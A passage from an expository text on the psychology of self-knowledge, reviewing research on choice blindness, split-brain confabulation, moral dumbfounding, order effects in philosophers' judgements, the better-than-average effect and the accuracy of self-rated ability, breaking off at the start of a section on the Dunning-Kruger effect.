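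Johansson and colleagues replied that they had by then tested close to 500 people, many of whom were astonished to learn of the trick. In the 2005 experiment they had also asked participants who reported no switches whether they would have noticed one, and 84 per cent said yes. Anyone who had kept quiet out of politeness could easily have admitted it then. The researchers had also tried the trick in a supermarket. Shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, then sampled their favourite again from a container whose contents the researchers had secretly switched. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and fewer than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

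Neither reply involved measuring what people noticed at the moment of the switch. Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tried to do so with 64 participants in two experiments. In the first, people chose between colour photographs on a computer; in the second, between black-and-white photographs of faces, as in the Lund experiments. In eight of 30 rounds, the computer then showed them the picture they had rejected. Participants looked at it for five seconds before explaining their choice, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end, the researchers revealed the switches and asked participants to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

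| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Switches reported at once | 56% | 60% |
| Switches picked out at the end | 84% | 43% |
| Unreported switches picked out at the end | 83% | 29% |
| Participants who mentioned switches before learning of them, among those whose answers were recorded | 30 of 34 | 11 of 20 |

Ten people in the first experiment never reported a switch at the time, yet they later picked out as many switches as everyone else. Nine of the ten said that they had taken the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment. Others thought that they had pressed the wrong key. Eight of the ten also said that they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. These eight knew that they hadn't chosen it, so they weren't confabulating. They resemble Swati, the imaginary shopper who heard a request for a justification and supplied one.

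The evidence from the sheet is good but not decisive. Someone who remembers choosing the lake and later describing the forest can work out that there was a switch, even if she didn't notice it at the time, as Grassi and colleagues acknowledge. Answers to direct questions are even weaker evidence. In the face experiment, only about half the participants mentioned switches before learning of them, but afterwards everyone who answered claimed to have noticed. Hindsight probably influenced some of those claims.

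Hindsight is less likely to influence pupil size. Participants' pupils widened more on switched rounds than on ordinary ones, whether or not they reported the switch at the time. The results are less clear for switches that people neither reported nor picked out later. For these, the widening was not statistically significant in the first experiment, which had only 16 such rounds by 11 people, but it was significant in the second. The researchers found no difference in pupil size between switches that people reported at once and those they didn't, but they warn that comparisons between such small groups could easily miss a difference.

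A widened pupil doesn't prove that someone knew about the switch, either, because the brain could register that something was wrong without the person becoming aware of it. Members of the Lund group also found wider pupils on unreported switches in an earlier study, and attributed them to mental effort. Grassi and colleagues consider awareness more likely, because so many of their participants could identify the switches later. That argument works well for the colour photographs but less well for the faces, where people failed to pick out 71 per cent of the switches they hadn't reported.

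These experiments show that the number of unreported switches is a poor measure of how many went unnoticed, but they don't show that choice blindness is an illusion. If people in the card experiment had noticed 29 per cent of the switches they didn't report, as in the computer experiment with faces, they would still have missed about half of all the switches. This is only a rough guide, because the card experiment used sleight of hand rather than a computer. People who see a card come straight across the table may trust their eyes over their memory, and they may also be more reluctant to accuse the person who passed it to them.

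Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, tested how trust in the experimenter affects reporting. In three experiments, they gave participants signs that the experimenter was competent or incompetent. Participants reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. They may have noticed just as many switches with a competent experimenter but found it harder to correct someone who seemed expert. They may also have checked more carefully when the experimenter seemed incompetent, and so noticed more switches.

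Politeness doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, because people still miss switches when their job is to report them. Vogel (2024) found this with false outcomes in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, a doctoral thesis from the Lund group. In *Exploring the mechanism of choice blindness*, a study from outside Lund, Olson, Artenie and colleagues also found that the effect doesn't require deception, but said it remains unclear how widely it generalises.

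Vogel proposes that people monitor their choices automatically but also reason about whether to trust what they see. If they have strong grounds to believe that an outcome is theirs, they may overlook signs that it isn't. People made the opposite mistake in Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), *The right face at the wrong place*, when they rejected the face they wanted because they seemed to have got it by making the wrong movement. They evidently judged which face they had chosen partly by what they had done, not only by their preference.

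The effect is also weaker for things people know well. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (2013) reports that studies had consistently found that only 20 to 35 per cent of participants detected the manipulation. But Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85 per cent of the switches, and another in which adults detected almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in exams.

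### A false report or a new choice?

Even people who miss the switch may be right about what they prefer. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, distinguish two interpretations. On the "choice error" reading, a person who defends the face she didn't choose is mistaken about her choice. On the "choice change" reading, believing that she chose this face leads her to prefer it, so she correctly reports what she now prefers but wrongly thinks she preferred it all along.

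If the second reading is right, people should stick with the option they were given, and they often do. When participants in one Lund study chose again between the same faces, they tended to pick the one they had defended. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett think that choice change fits moral and political opinions especially well, and draw on a survey that Hall and colleagues carried out shortly before a Swedish election. Participants rated their agreement with moral statements on a nine-point scale. A trick questionnaire then reversed two of the statements while leaving the ratings in place, so someone who had agreed that an action was wrong now appeared to have agreed that it was right. Participants then explained their ratings aloud.

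Of the participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement. Those who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no more likely to catch the reversals. Participants missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had chosen the most extreme rating. They can't have been merely skimming the page, because the experimenter had also read their supposed view back to them for confirmation.

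A later study of political attitudes tested whether giving reasons made a difference by asking half of the participants only to acknowledge their altered answers and the other half to explain them. Both groups' opinions moved towards the altered answers and were still shifted a week later, but the shift was much larger among those who had given reasons. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, found something similar for religion. Many participants endorsed and justified the opposite of what they had said about questions such as life after death. Their religious attitudes afterwards moved in the same direction by more than one standard deviation, a large effect. Believers were no less likely than atheists to notice that their answers had been altered.

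Such lasting shifts are hard to explain if people were merely humouring the experimenter. They also show that a made-up reason can become a real one, since someone who has argued for a policy may keep supporting it partly because of her own argument. But even if people's preferences changed, that wouldn't make their explanations of past choices correct. Participants often said "I chose her because", though the face they were holding had not played that part in their choice. They may know what they now prefer while being wrong about what they chose and why.

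### The chicken and the shovel

The best-known example of an invented explanation comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. Each half mostly sees the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left half can speak. An experimenter can therefore show the right half something that the left half doesn't see.

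In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described showing a patient known as P.S. two pictures at once, a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. From a set of cards, he picked a chicken with his right hand to go with the claw and a shovel with his left hand to go with the snow. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

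Gazzaniga and LeDoux had planted the cause of a single choice by showing P.S. the snow scene, so they knew why his left hand had picked the shovel. His speaking hemisphere apparently did not. It could see only the shovel, the chicken and the claw, and his answer fitted all three. An outsider who had watched his hands and seen only the claw could have given the same explanation. In another of Gazzaniga's demonstrations, a patient's right hemisphere received the instruction to walk. He stood up and, when asked why, said he was going to get a drink.

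Gazzaniga went on to propose that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that continually looks for explanations of what a person does and feels. On this hypothesis, everyone has an interpreter, and surgery only exposes it by depriving it of information. The person then explains their behaviour anyway instead of admitting that they don't know the reason for it.

Some later evidence is consistent with the idea that the left hemisphere looks for patterns. In *The Left Hemisphere's Role in Hypothesis Formation* (2000), George Wolford, Michael Miller and Gazzaniga had split-brain patients guess where on a screen a shape would appear next. The order was random, but the shape appeared in one place more often. If it appears at the top three times in four, always guessing "top" is right 75 per cent of the time, while guessing "top" on three-quarters of turns is right only 62.5 per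 cent. The right hemisphere mostly chose the more common place. The left matched the frequencies, as though trying to work out the sequence, and did worse. But in 2005 Miller and M. Valsangkar-Smyth reported that the right hemisphere also matched frequencies when the task involved faces, which it is good at processing. Looking for patterns may therefore not depend on a single system in the left hemisphere.

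Researchers also disagree about how completely the operation divides a mind. Yair Pinto and colleagues, in *Split Brain: Divided Perception but Undivided Consciousness* (2017), tested two patients who could say where a shape appeared anywhere in their visual field, or point to it with either hand, but neither could tell whether two shapes on opposite sides were the same. Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and others replied that one half of the brain may pick up cues from movements the other half controls. If some information does get across, experimenters have to check in each case whether it reached the speaking half.

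The shovel case is strong evidence that a person can explain an action fluently without access to its cause, but much weaker evidence about how often people with intact brains do so. Only a few patients have given such explanations, all after years of epilepsy and major surgery, and P.S.'s right hemisphere understood an unusual amount of language. In a healthy brain, the speaking half would normally have received the snow scene. Vogel offers some evidence from healthy people. When they explained choices they hadn't made, their brains used a network that also helps people understand others. This fits the idea that people interpret themselves as they interpret others, but the same brain region can serve several kinds of thinking, so the overlap doesn't prove that people use the same method for both.

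### When reasons run out

Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy also looked for invented reasons in *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000), an unpublished but much-discussed study. They tried to take people's reasons away rather than plant a cause. In one of their stories, a brother and sister on holiday decide to have sex. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards, but decide not to do it again.

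Most of the students interviewed said the siblings had done something wrong. When asked why, they often mentioned the risk of a deformed child or emotional damage, and the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many students then dropped the reason but kept the judgement, and some said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt used the result to argue that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards.

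The argument assumes that if the risk of a deformed child had produced the judgement, removing the risk should have weakened it. But a judgement can rest on several reasons, and losing one needn't change it. People also may not believe the story's claim that there is no risk, in which case the interviewer hasn't removed that reason.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman pursued this objection in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). Many of their participants did not accept that the siblings' act was harmless. Others agreed that breaking an established moral norm for fun is wrong even when nobody gets hurt. Once the researchers set aside people who held either view, hardly anyone still condemned the act without a reason. On this account, the students in the original study had reasons, but the interviewer refused to count them. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson had argued in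 2012 that playing Russian roulette is wrong even if nobody is injured, and that someone can likewise condemn the siblings for taking a serious risk that happened to turn out well.

Cillian McHugh and colleagues developed a more standardised way to detect dumbfounding. In *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding* (2017), they repeated the interviews and then moved the task to a computer, where participants could choose an answer saying that the act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Some participants chose it. Others gave answers like "it's just wrong", which restate the judgement without supporting it.

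In *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020), McHugh and colleagues responded to Royzman's criticism by arguing that agreeing with a reason a researcher supplies doesn't show that the reason produced the judgement, since people may accept any respectable justification for what they already think. They therefore looked for participants who had mentioned the reason in their own words, agreed with it when they saw it, and applied it consistently to other cases. Few met all three conditions when the reason was harm, and some of the others still appeared dumbfounded. In 2023 the same group also reported dumbfounding in samples from outside the West.

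McHugh's first condition is reasonable, but the consistency test may be too strict. The researchers asked, for example, about risky activities such as contact sports. Someone can think the siblings risked their relationship too lightly and still enjoy rugby, because she sees the two risks as different in kind. People may also have reasons they struggle to put into words, just as they can recognise bad grammar but be unable to state the rule.

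Dumbfounding is real in the limited sense that some people stand by a moral judgement while admitting that they can't defend it. How common it is depends heavily on what a researcher counts as having a reason. It is also only indirect evidence of rationalisation, because a student who says "I can't explain it" has accurately reported the limits of her self-knowledge. The student who confidently cited birth defects is more likely to have been rationalising, but nobody can be sure that this worry played no part in her judgement.

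### Experts and their principles

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether professional philosophers, who spend their careers checking judgements against principles, do better. They gave philosophers, other academics and non-academics moral dilemmas in different orders, then asked whether they accepted general principles relevant to them.

One pair of cases concerned a runaway vehicle about to kill five people. In "Switch", someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In "Push", someone can stop it only by shoving a person into its path. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to use a person's death as a means to a good end than to cause it as a side effect, which would explain why "Push" seems worse. People who read "Push" first tended to condemn it and then judge "Switch" more harshly too, so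 they judged the two cases more alike. Those who read "Switch" first more often approved of it and still condemned "Push".

The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which principles they endorsed. Those who saw the cases in an order that encouraged treating them alike were less likely to accept the doctrine of double effect afterwards. A philosopher who then cited her view of the doctrine to explain her verdicts would seem to have reasoned from principle to case, even though the order had influenced her verdicts and her view of the doctrine had apparently followed from them.

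Changing a principle to fit one's verdicts isn't in itself a mistake, and many philosophers recommend adjusting each in the light of the other. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood have argued that order effects can be rational, because people may learn something from the first case that bears on the second. But people who read both cases had the same information by the end, whichever came first, and it is hard to see why the order should determine whether a general principle is true. Schwitzgebel and Cushman measured which principles philosophers accepted but didn't ask them to explain their verdicts, so the experiment shows how a rationalisation could arise, but not that anyone gave one.

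Their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), came closer to testing self-knowledge. Making philosophers pause and consider other versions of a case did not reduce the effect of order on their verdicts. The effect was no smaller among those who claimed expertise on the issue, or among those who said they'd had a stable opinion about it before the experiment.

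## How much do people overrate their own character?

The philosophers who told Schwitzgebel and Cushman that they had expertise or a stable opinion seem to have overrated their own judgement. Most research on flattering self-descriptions uses a simpler test and asks people how they compare with an average peer. In 1976–77 the College Board asked this of about a million students taking the SAT, an American university entrance test. Sixty per cent said they were above average in athletic ability, 70 per cent in leadership and 85 per cent in getting along with others. Zell and colleagues also cite a survey at the University of Nebraska in which 94 per cent of the teaching staff rated themselves above-average teachers.

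### Four ways of asking

Each of the four versions of the comparison needs a different assumption before the answers count as evidence of bias.

| Method | What Elena would answer | What the researcher assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | How honest she is compared with the average colleague, from "much less" to "much more" | She thinks about her colleagues as well as herself |
| Indirect | How honest she is, and separately how honest the average colleague is | She uses both scales in the same way |
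| Forced choice | Whether she is above or below average in honesty | About half of the staff really are above average |
| Percentile | What percentage of her colleagues she surpasses in honesty | She can turn an impression into a rank |

The direct question is the easiest to answer carelessly. People's answers to it reflect their opinions of themselves more than their opinions of the average person, so Elena may tick "more honest" simply because she thinks she is honest. With separate scales, she has to rate her colleagues too. The forced choice has no option for someone who thinks she is about average, and she may round upwards. The percentile question is the least ambiguous of the four.

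### The size of the effect

Zell and colleagues pooled 124 articles, which reported on 291 separate samples and 965,307 people. Five enormous samples supplied about 920,000 of those people, but they did not drive the main result, since a plain average that gave every sample equal weight came out the same. The researchers measured the effect as dz:

dz = average gap between self and average peer ÷ standard deviation of that gap

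The standard deviation measures how much the gap varies from person to person. The pooled dz, which is the average gap divided by that standard deviation, was 0.78 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.71 to 0.84). If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 78 per cent of people place themselves above the average peer. The match between 0.78 and 78 per cent is a coincidence, since a dz of 0.5 corresponds to 69 per cent and a dz of 1 to 84 per cent.

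Drivers' ratings of themselves show how the measure works. Svenson (1981) asked 161 Swedes and Americans to rank their driving against that of the other participants, and most ranked themselves well above the middle. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the study online with 1,203 Americans, who compared themselves with other drivers in their state. One group rated their safety from 1 to 7, where 4 meant average. Their mean was 5.5, with a standard deviation of 1.08, so dz was 1.5 ÷ 1.08, or 1.39. If the ratings followed a bell curve, 92 per cent of the group would have rated themselves above average. In fact 81 per cent chose a number above 4, and 16 per cent chose 4.

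A dz can be large even when people place themselves only slightly above average. A dz of 0.78 can come from a typical gap of half a point if the gap is similar for most people, or from a gap of two points if it varies widely between them.

The answer options on a questionnaire can also affect how many people rate themselves above average. Koppel and colleagues gave other drivers a percentile scale with no option for exactly average, and 91 per cent ranked their skill above the median. When the researchers added a midpoint labelled "average", 15 per cent chose it and the share above the median fell to 78 per cent. The change made little difference to how drivers ranked their safety, with 93 per cent above the median on one scale and 91 per cent on the other.

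Across the whole literature, dz was 1.00 for forced choices, 0.91 for direct comparisons, 0.70 for separate scales and 0.62 for percentiles. The methods that leave less room for careless answers yield smaller but still substantial effects. Only seven samples came from studies that used the forced choice alone. Results also varied widely between samples. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Zell and colleagues estimated, the true effect is absent or reversed in about 7 per cent of studies.

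Zell and colleagues included only published articles, so they may have missed studies that found no effect. Most of their checks for this barely changed the estimate. Under the most severe assumption about selective publication, the overall dz fell to 0.50, but the dz for the percentile method fell to 0.21 and the dz for abilities to 0.09. The evidence that people overrate their abilities relative to others is therefore less secure than it appears from the overall estimate.

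### Which traits, and whose?

People rate themselves further above average on personality traits (dz, a standardised effect size, is 0.89) than on abilities (0.51). The bias is also stronger for good traits than for bad ones. In 36 samples that covered both, people rated themselves as having more of the good traits than average (dz = 0.92) and less of the bad ones (dz = 0.62).

The tendency to rate oneself above average reverses on hard tasks. Across seven samples, people placed themselves above average on easy abilities (1.10) and below average on hard ones (-0.52). A person who can't juggle tends to rate herself a worse juggler than most, forgetting that most people can't juggle either. A wish to feel superior wouldn't produce that result, so at least part of the effect comes from people judging their own ability without considering everyone else's.

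The evidence is mixed on whether East Asians show a smaller effect, as is usually reported. Across all the studies, Zell and colleagues found no significant difference between East Asian samples and samples from countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia. But in 11 studies that tested both groups in the same way, the effect size (dz) was 0.40 for East Asian participants and 0.98 for Western ones.

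| | Western participants | East Asian participants |
|---|---|---|
| Individualistic traits, such as "independent" | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Collectivistic traits, such as "loyal" | 0.96 | 1.03 |

On this evidence, people in both groups think themselves unusually loyal and cooperative, and East Asians are more modest only about standing out. Three studies are too few to settle the matter, especially as the meta-analysis included only work published in English. More recent work covers a somewhat wider range of questions and countries. *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* (the Latin means "first among equals") cites surveys in which people in Sweden, India, Britain and the United States rated their own behaviour towards the environment as better than average. In another survey, people in Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden thought they had followed the Covid-19 rules more strictly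 than others.

The effect is about the same size in men and women, and in students and everyone else. It shrinks with age, from a predicted 0.88 at age 20 to 0.44 at age 70.

### Better than average at being good

People overrate themselves most on moral traits. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) had online workers rate how well each of 30 traits described them and the average person, on scales from 1 to 7. On average, the workers gave themselves 6.1 for "trustworthy" and the average person 4.3, but for "sociable" they gave themselves 4.3 and the average person 5.0.

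Some of this gap may be reasonable. Elena knows much more about her own honesty than about a stranger's, and a cautious judge who knows little about someone will rate them near the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay tried to measure how much of the gap this caution could justify.

They first measured how steeply each person's ratings rose with the desirability of the trait. Someone who claims every virtue and denies every vice has a steep slope. They then measured typicality by how well each person's self-ratings predicted the group's average self-ratings. If typicality is 1, people can describe the average person by describing themselves, and no gap between the two sets of ratings is justified. If it is 0.5, their self-ratings are a weaker clue to the average person, so the slope for the average person should be half as steep as their own. Dividing the slope for the average person by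 typicality therefore shows how steep the self-ratings could reasonably have been.

| | Morality | Competence and drive | Sociability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of self-ratings | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Slope of ratings of the average person | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Typicality | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Self-rating slope that caution can justify | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Unjustified part (from unrounded figures) | 0.50 | 0.42 | -0.01 |
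| People whose ratings had an unjustified part | 90% | 81% | 50% |

For sociability, caution about rating other people explains all of the gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate the average person. For morality, it explains almost none. Nearly everyone in the sample claimed to be honest, fair and trustworthy, so each person's own claim was evidence that others would claim the same. They rated the average person as if they didn't have this evidence.

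"Unjustified" here means that the two ratings don't fit together, which doesn't show which one is wrong. Tappin and McKay compared people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of the average person, and did not measure how honest anyone was. If the workers deserved their 6.1 for trustworthiness, their mistake was underrating everyone else. Tappin and McKay suggest that underrating strangers may be sensible, since trusting a cheat can do more harm than doubting an honest person. The calculation also treats a person's view of herself as her main clue to other people, though she may have other evidence, such as having been burgled twice.

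A 2014 study of prisoners by Constantine Sedikides and colleagues comes closer to an outside check on people's self-ratings. Tappin and McKay report that violent criminals in the study considered themselves more moral than law-abiding people in the community. A conviction for violence is a reason to doubt such a claim, although it doesn't show how honest or generous the person is.

A sense of moral superiority is also a poor guide to who behaves well. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* reviews conflicting results. In one study, people who felt more superior were neither more nor less trustworthy than others in games played for money. In another, criticising someone else made people feel superior, and they behaved better in later tasks.

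### Could most people be right?

A small number of habitual liars may pull down the average for honesty, so most people really would be more honest than the mean, just as nine of the ten employees really did work more hours than the mean. That could explain some of the results from the direct, indirect and forced-choice methods, but not why most people place themselves above the median.

Two economists found a way in which even that could be rational. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argue that people who are unsure of their own standing, and who reason perfectly from the evidence they have, can mostly rank themselves in the top half. An earlier version of their argument, *Overconfidence?* (2007), imagines three equally large groups of drivers with different chances of causing an accident in a given period. With 300 drivers, the numbers would be:

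| Skill | Chance of an accident | Drivers with no accident | Drivers with an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Medium | 2 in 5 | 60 | 40 |
| Low | 4 in 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | | 180 | 120 |

At first, no driver knows her own skill. After the period, a driver who has had no accident knows that she is one of 180 such drivers, 100 of whom are highly skilled. She should therefore put her chance of being in the best third at 5 in 9, or 56 per cent. Sixty per cent of all drivers are in her position. They will all say that they are probably better than the median driver, and none of them has made a mistake in reasoning, though 80 of the 180 are not in the best third.

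Real drivers have far fewer accidents than this, but the argument holds as long as most people get mildly good news about themselves and a minority get bad news. This may be even truer of character than of driving. Most people have never been caught in a serious theft or fraud, so each of them has some reason to think they are more honest than average. The argument also explains why people rank themselves low on hard tasks, since most people fail at them and so get bad news.

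Surveys that report only how many people rank themselves in the top half therefore cannot show that anyone is wrong. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, set out what would. In a rational population, the chances that people give themselves of being in the top 30 per cent must average out at 30 per cent. More generally, if a share x of people believe they have at least a probability q of being in the top y, their beliefs can all be rational only if

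qx ≤ y

Suppose that people who place themselves in the top 30 per cent think they have at least an even chance of belonging there. Then q is 0.5 and y is 0.3, so at most 60 per cent of people can rationally make the claim. Of the Americans who answered one of Svenson's questions, 82.5 per cent made it. In the replication by Koppel and colleagues, the figures for safety were 71 per cent on one percentile scale and 69 per cent on the other, both above the limit. For skill, the figure on the first scale was 61 per cent, an excess that chance could explain in a group of about 400, and the figure on the second was 52 per cent, which is within the limit.

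People seem to overrate how safely they drive, but the evidence about skill is compatible with rational uncertainty. Even the result for safety depends on what people mean by their answers. Benoît and colleagues call the assumption of an even chance plausible but "by no means certain", because someone might name their most likely rank instead. The online drivers were also comparing themselves with everyone in their state, and they may have been safer than most, whereas Svenson's participants ranked themselves within their own group and could not all have been safer than most of it.

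Benoît and colleagues avoided the problem of interpretation by having people bet. In their first experiment, 129 people saw a sample of an easy quiz and then chose between two ways of winning $10. They could bet on scoring in the top 30 per cent, or draw a poker chip from a bag with an even chance of winning. Anyone who cares only about the money should bet on the quiz only if she thinks she has at least an even chance of scoring that high, so the 60 per cent limit applies. In both this experiment and a second one, people placed themselves too high, though not on every test the researchers ran. Two other teams had also found genuine overplacement with sound methods, and two had not.

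Bets are good evidence that people aren't merely boasting. Zell and colleagues cite experiments in which people bet money on being better than others, and in which paying for accuracy failed to remove the bias. But people may enjoy betting on themselves, so a bet can exaggerate how good they think they are. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025) cites research by Owens and colleagues which concluded that such choices probably lead researchers to overestimate overconfidence. The experiments also used quizzes, which have scores, and there is no comparable score to settle a bet on who is kinder.

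For traits, the results from separate scales are harder to explain by uncertainty. In the example of the 300 drivers, those without an accident should expect a 2 in 9 chance of causing one next time, and the others a 2 in 3 chance. The average over all the drivers is 2 in 5, which is the true average. If people report their expected standing, the optimists and pessimists cancel out and dz should be zero, but Zell and colleagues found 0.70. They don't cancel out if people instead report the level they think most likely, since 60 per cent of the drivers would then say "high" and 40 per cent "low". They can also fail to cancel out if people don't know what others are like, which Svenson had already suggested might explain his results.

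In an experiment by Mark Alicke and colleagues, participants rated themselves and were later given their own ratings, presented as those of the average person. According to Zell and colleagues, participants still rated themselves above that average. They can't have done so because they lacked information about the average person, and their second rating of themselves contradicted their first.

### What counts as a hard worker?

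Traits are also vague, and people tend to define them by what they do well. If a careful driver defines safety as keeping to the speed limit, and a quick one defines it as reacting in time, each can be right, by his own definition, that he is the safer driver. Zell and colleagues report that the better-than-average effect is larger for traits that are abstract, vague or hard to check, and they give this as a likely reason it is larger for personality than for ability.

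For some traits, vagueness could in principle produce the entire effect without anyone being wrong by their own definition. It can't explain all of the effect where researchers fix the standard, as in a quiz, and it doesn't explain why people rate themselves above their own earlier rating. Part of the effect may come from how people judge any individual, including themselves. People also rate their children, their partners and even randomly chosen strangers above average, apparently because they think better of an individual than of a group. But they rate themselves above specific individuals too, so this explains only part of the gap.

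No study has measured how much of the pooled effect of 0.78 comes from each of vagueness, reasonable uncertainty, neglect of other people and real self-flattery. The evidence for self-flattery is strongest for moral traits, but these are also the traits for which people are freest to choose their own standard. Suppose Elena thinks she works harder than her colleagues because she stays late, while the man at the next desk thinks the same of himself because he answers every email within the hour. Both may describe their own habits accurately, but their comparisons go wrong because each judges the other by a standard the other wasn't trying to meet.

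## How well do people judge their own abilities?

Self-ratings of ability are often easier to check than self-ratings of how hard someone works, because many abilities can be scored. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses comparing such scores with self-ratings in school work, sport, medicine, jobs and other fields. The average correlation between self-rated and measured ability was 0.29.

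Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Here that share is 0.084, so self-ratings account for about 8 per cent of the differences in measured ability. If self-ratings and scores both follow bell curves, then for two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating will also have the higher score about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

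| Ability | Meta-analyses | Correlation | How often the person with the higher self-rating scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language competence | 1 | 0.63 | 72% |
| Academic ability | 7 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Intelligence | 1 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Sport | 2 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Job skills | 6 | 0.26 | 58% |
| Medical skills | 1 | 0.22 | 57% |
| Memory | 1 | 0.15 | 55% |
| Nonverbal skills, such as reading expressions | 1 | 0.09 | 53% |

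Zell and Krizan attribute the differences largely to feedback. People who speak a language badly find out whenever a listener looks puzzled, but people who think they can spot liars rarely learn which of their suspects were lying. The figures for language and nonverbal skills each come from a single meta-analysis, so the gap between them may be slightly narrower than it looks.

People also judge their abilities more accurately when the question is specific. In seven meta-analyses that compared specific and general questions, the average correlation was 0.28 for specific questions and 0.18 for general ones. A basketball player can judge her free throws better than her athleticism, partly because "athleticism" is vaguer. Self-ratings were also somewhat more accurate for simple tasks than complex ones, and for familiar tasks than unfamiliar ones.

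People judge their abilities only slightly more accurately after taking a test than before it. The correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.27 for ratings made before the test and 0.29 for ratings made afterwards. Zell and Krizan suggest that people's existing opinions of themselves affect how they experience the test, so that someone who thinks she is bad at maths finds it harder than a classmate who does equally well.

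The correlation of 0.29 probably understates how well people know their own abilities, because the measures of ability contain errors too. A supervisor, for example, may misjudge an employee who has judged herself correctly. In ten meta-analyses that reported figures with and without a correction for measurement error, the correction raised the average from 0.27 to 0.35, which still accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation.

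### Three kinds of overconfidence

A correlation can't show whether people rate themselves too high, as the Leeds office illustrated. Nor is "too high" a single thing. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, point out that researchers had used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors:

- **Overestimation** is thinking that one did better than one did, such as believing that one got five answers right when the true number was three.
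- **Overplacement** is ranking oneself too high among other people, such as believing that one came top when half the class did better.
- **Overprecision** is being too sure of one's answer, as when the ranges that someone is 90 per cent certain of contain the truth only 70 per cent of the time.

Moore and Healy measured all three in the same people. They had 82 participants take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard. Before and after each quiz, participants estimated the probability of every possible score, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. The researchers paid them more for accurate estimates.

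Before the quizzes, participants expected both themselves and the other person to score 5.36 on average, so they showed no sign of thinking themselves better than others. After hard quizzes, they overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than other people. After easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better than others.

Moore and Healy explain the reversal by what people know. Someone who has just finished a quiz has a rough idea of how she did and a much rougher idea of how anyone else did. It makes sense to correct a rough idea by moving it towards what one expected beforehand, and the rougher the idea, the bigger the correction should be. In a simple form:

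estimate = m + k(x − m)

Here m is the score she expected before the quiz, x is her actual score, and k is how far the quiz changed her mind. Suppose she expected 5, k is 0.8 for her own score and 0.5 for other people's, and everyone gets the same score.

| | Hard quiz | Easy quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's actual score | 1 | 9 |
| Her estimate of her own score | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Her estimate of someone else's score | 3 | 7 |
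| Error about her own score | +0.8 | -0.8 |
| Error about her lead over others | -1.2 | +1.2 |
| Average error about own score in the experiment | +0.79 | -0.22 |
| Average error about lead over others in the experiment | -1.36 | +0.48 |

On a hard quiz, people overestimate their own scores but overestimate other people's even more, so they think they did worse than others. The errors in the experiment were smaller on easy quizzes, probably because people can tell that they know the capital of the United States but are less sure whether they have correctly named the best-selling album of all time.

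This result can't be due to people forgetting about others, as poor jugglers seem to do, because participants had to give a separate estimate for the other person.

Overprecision didn't reverse. Participants were on average 90.5 per cent confident in their ranges, but the ranges contained the true score only 73.1 per cent of the time. The lowest figure, 55.1 per cent, was for ranges given before the quiz. The theory explains how uncertainty produces the other two errors, but Moore and Healy say it does little to explain why people are too certain.

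The experiment used trivia, which people have little reason to flatter themselves about. It doesn't show that wishful thinking is also absent when they judge their intelligence or skill at work.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The best-known claim about self-assessment is that the people who are worst at something are the least able to see how bad they are. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that unskilled people carry a "dual burden" of making mistakes and lacking the knowledge to spot them. For example, someone needs the same knowledge to write a grammatical sentence as to recognise an ungrammatical one.

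Kruger and Dunning tested students at Cornell University in four studies. In one, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored the ratings by how well they matched those of professional comedians. The bottom quarter of students ranked at the 12th percentile on average, but put their ability to recognise what's funny at the 58th.

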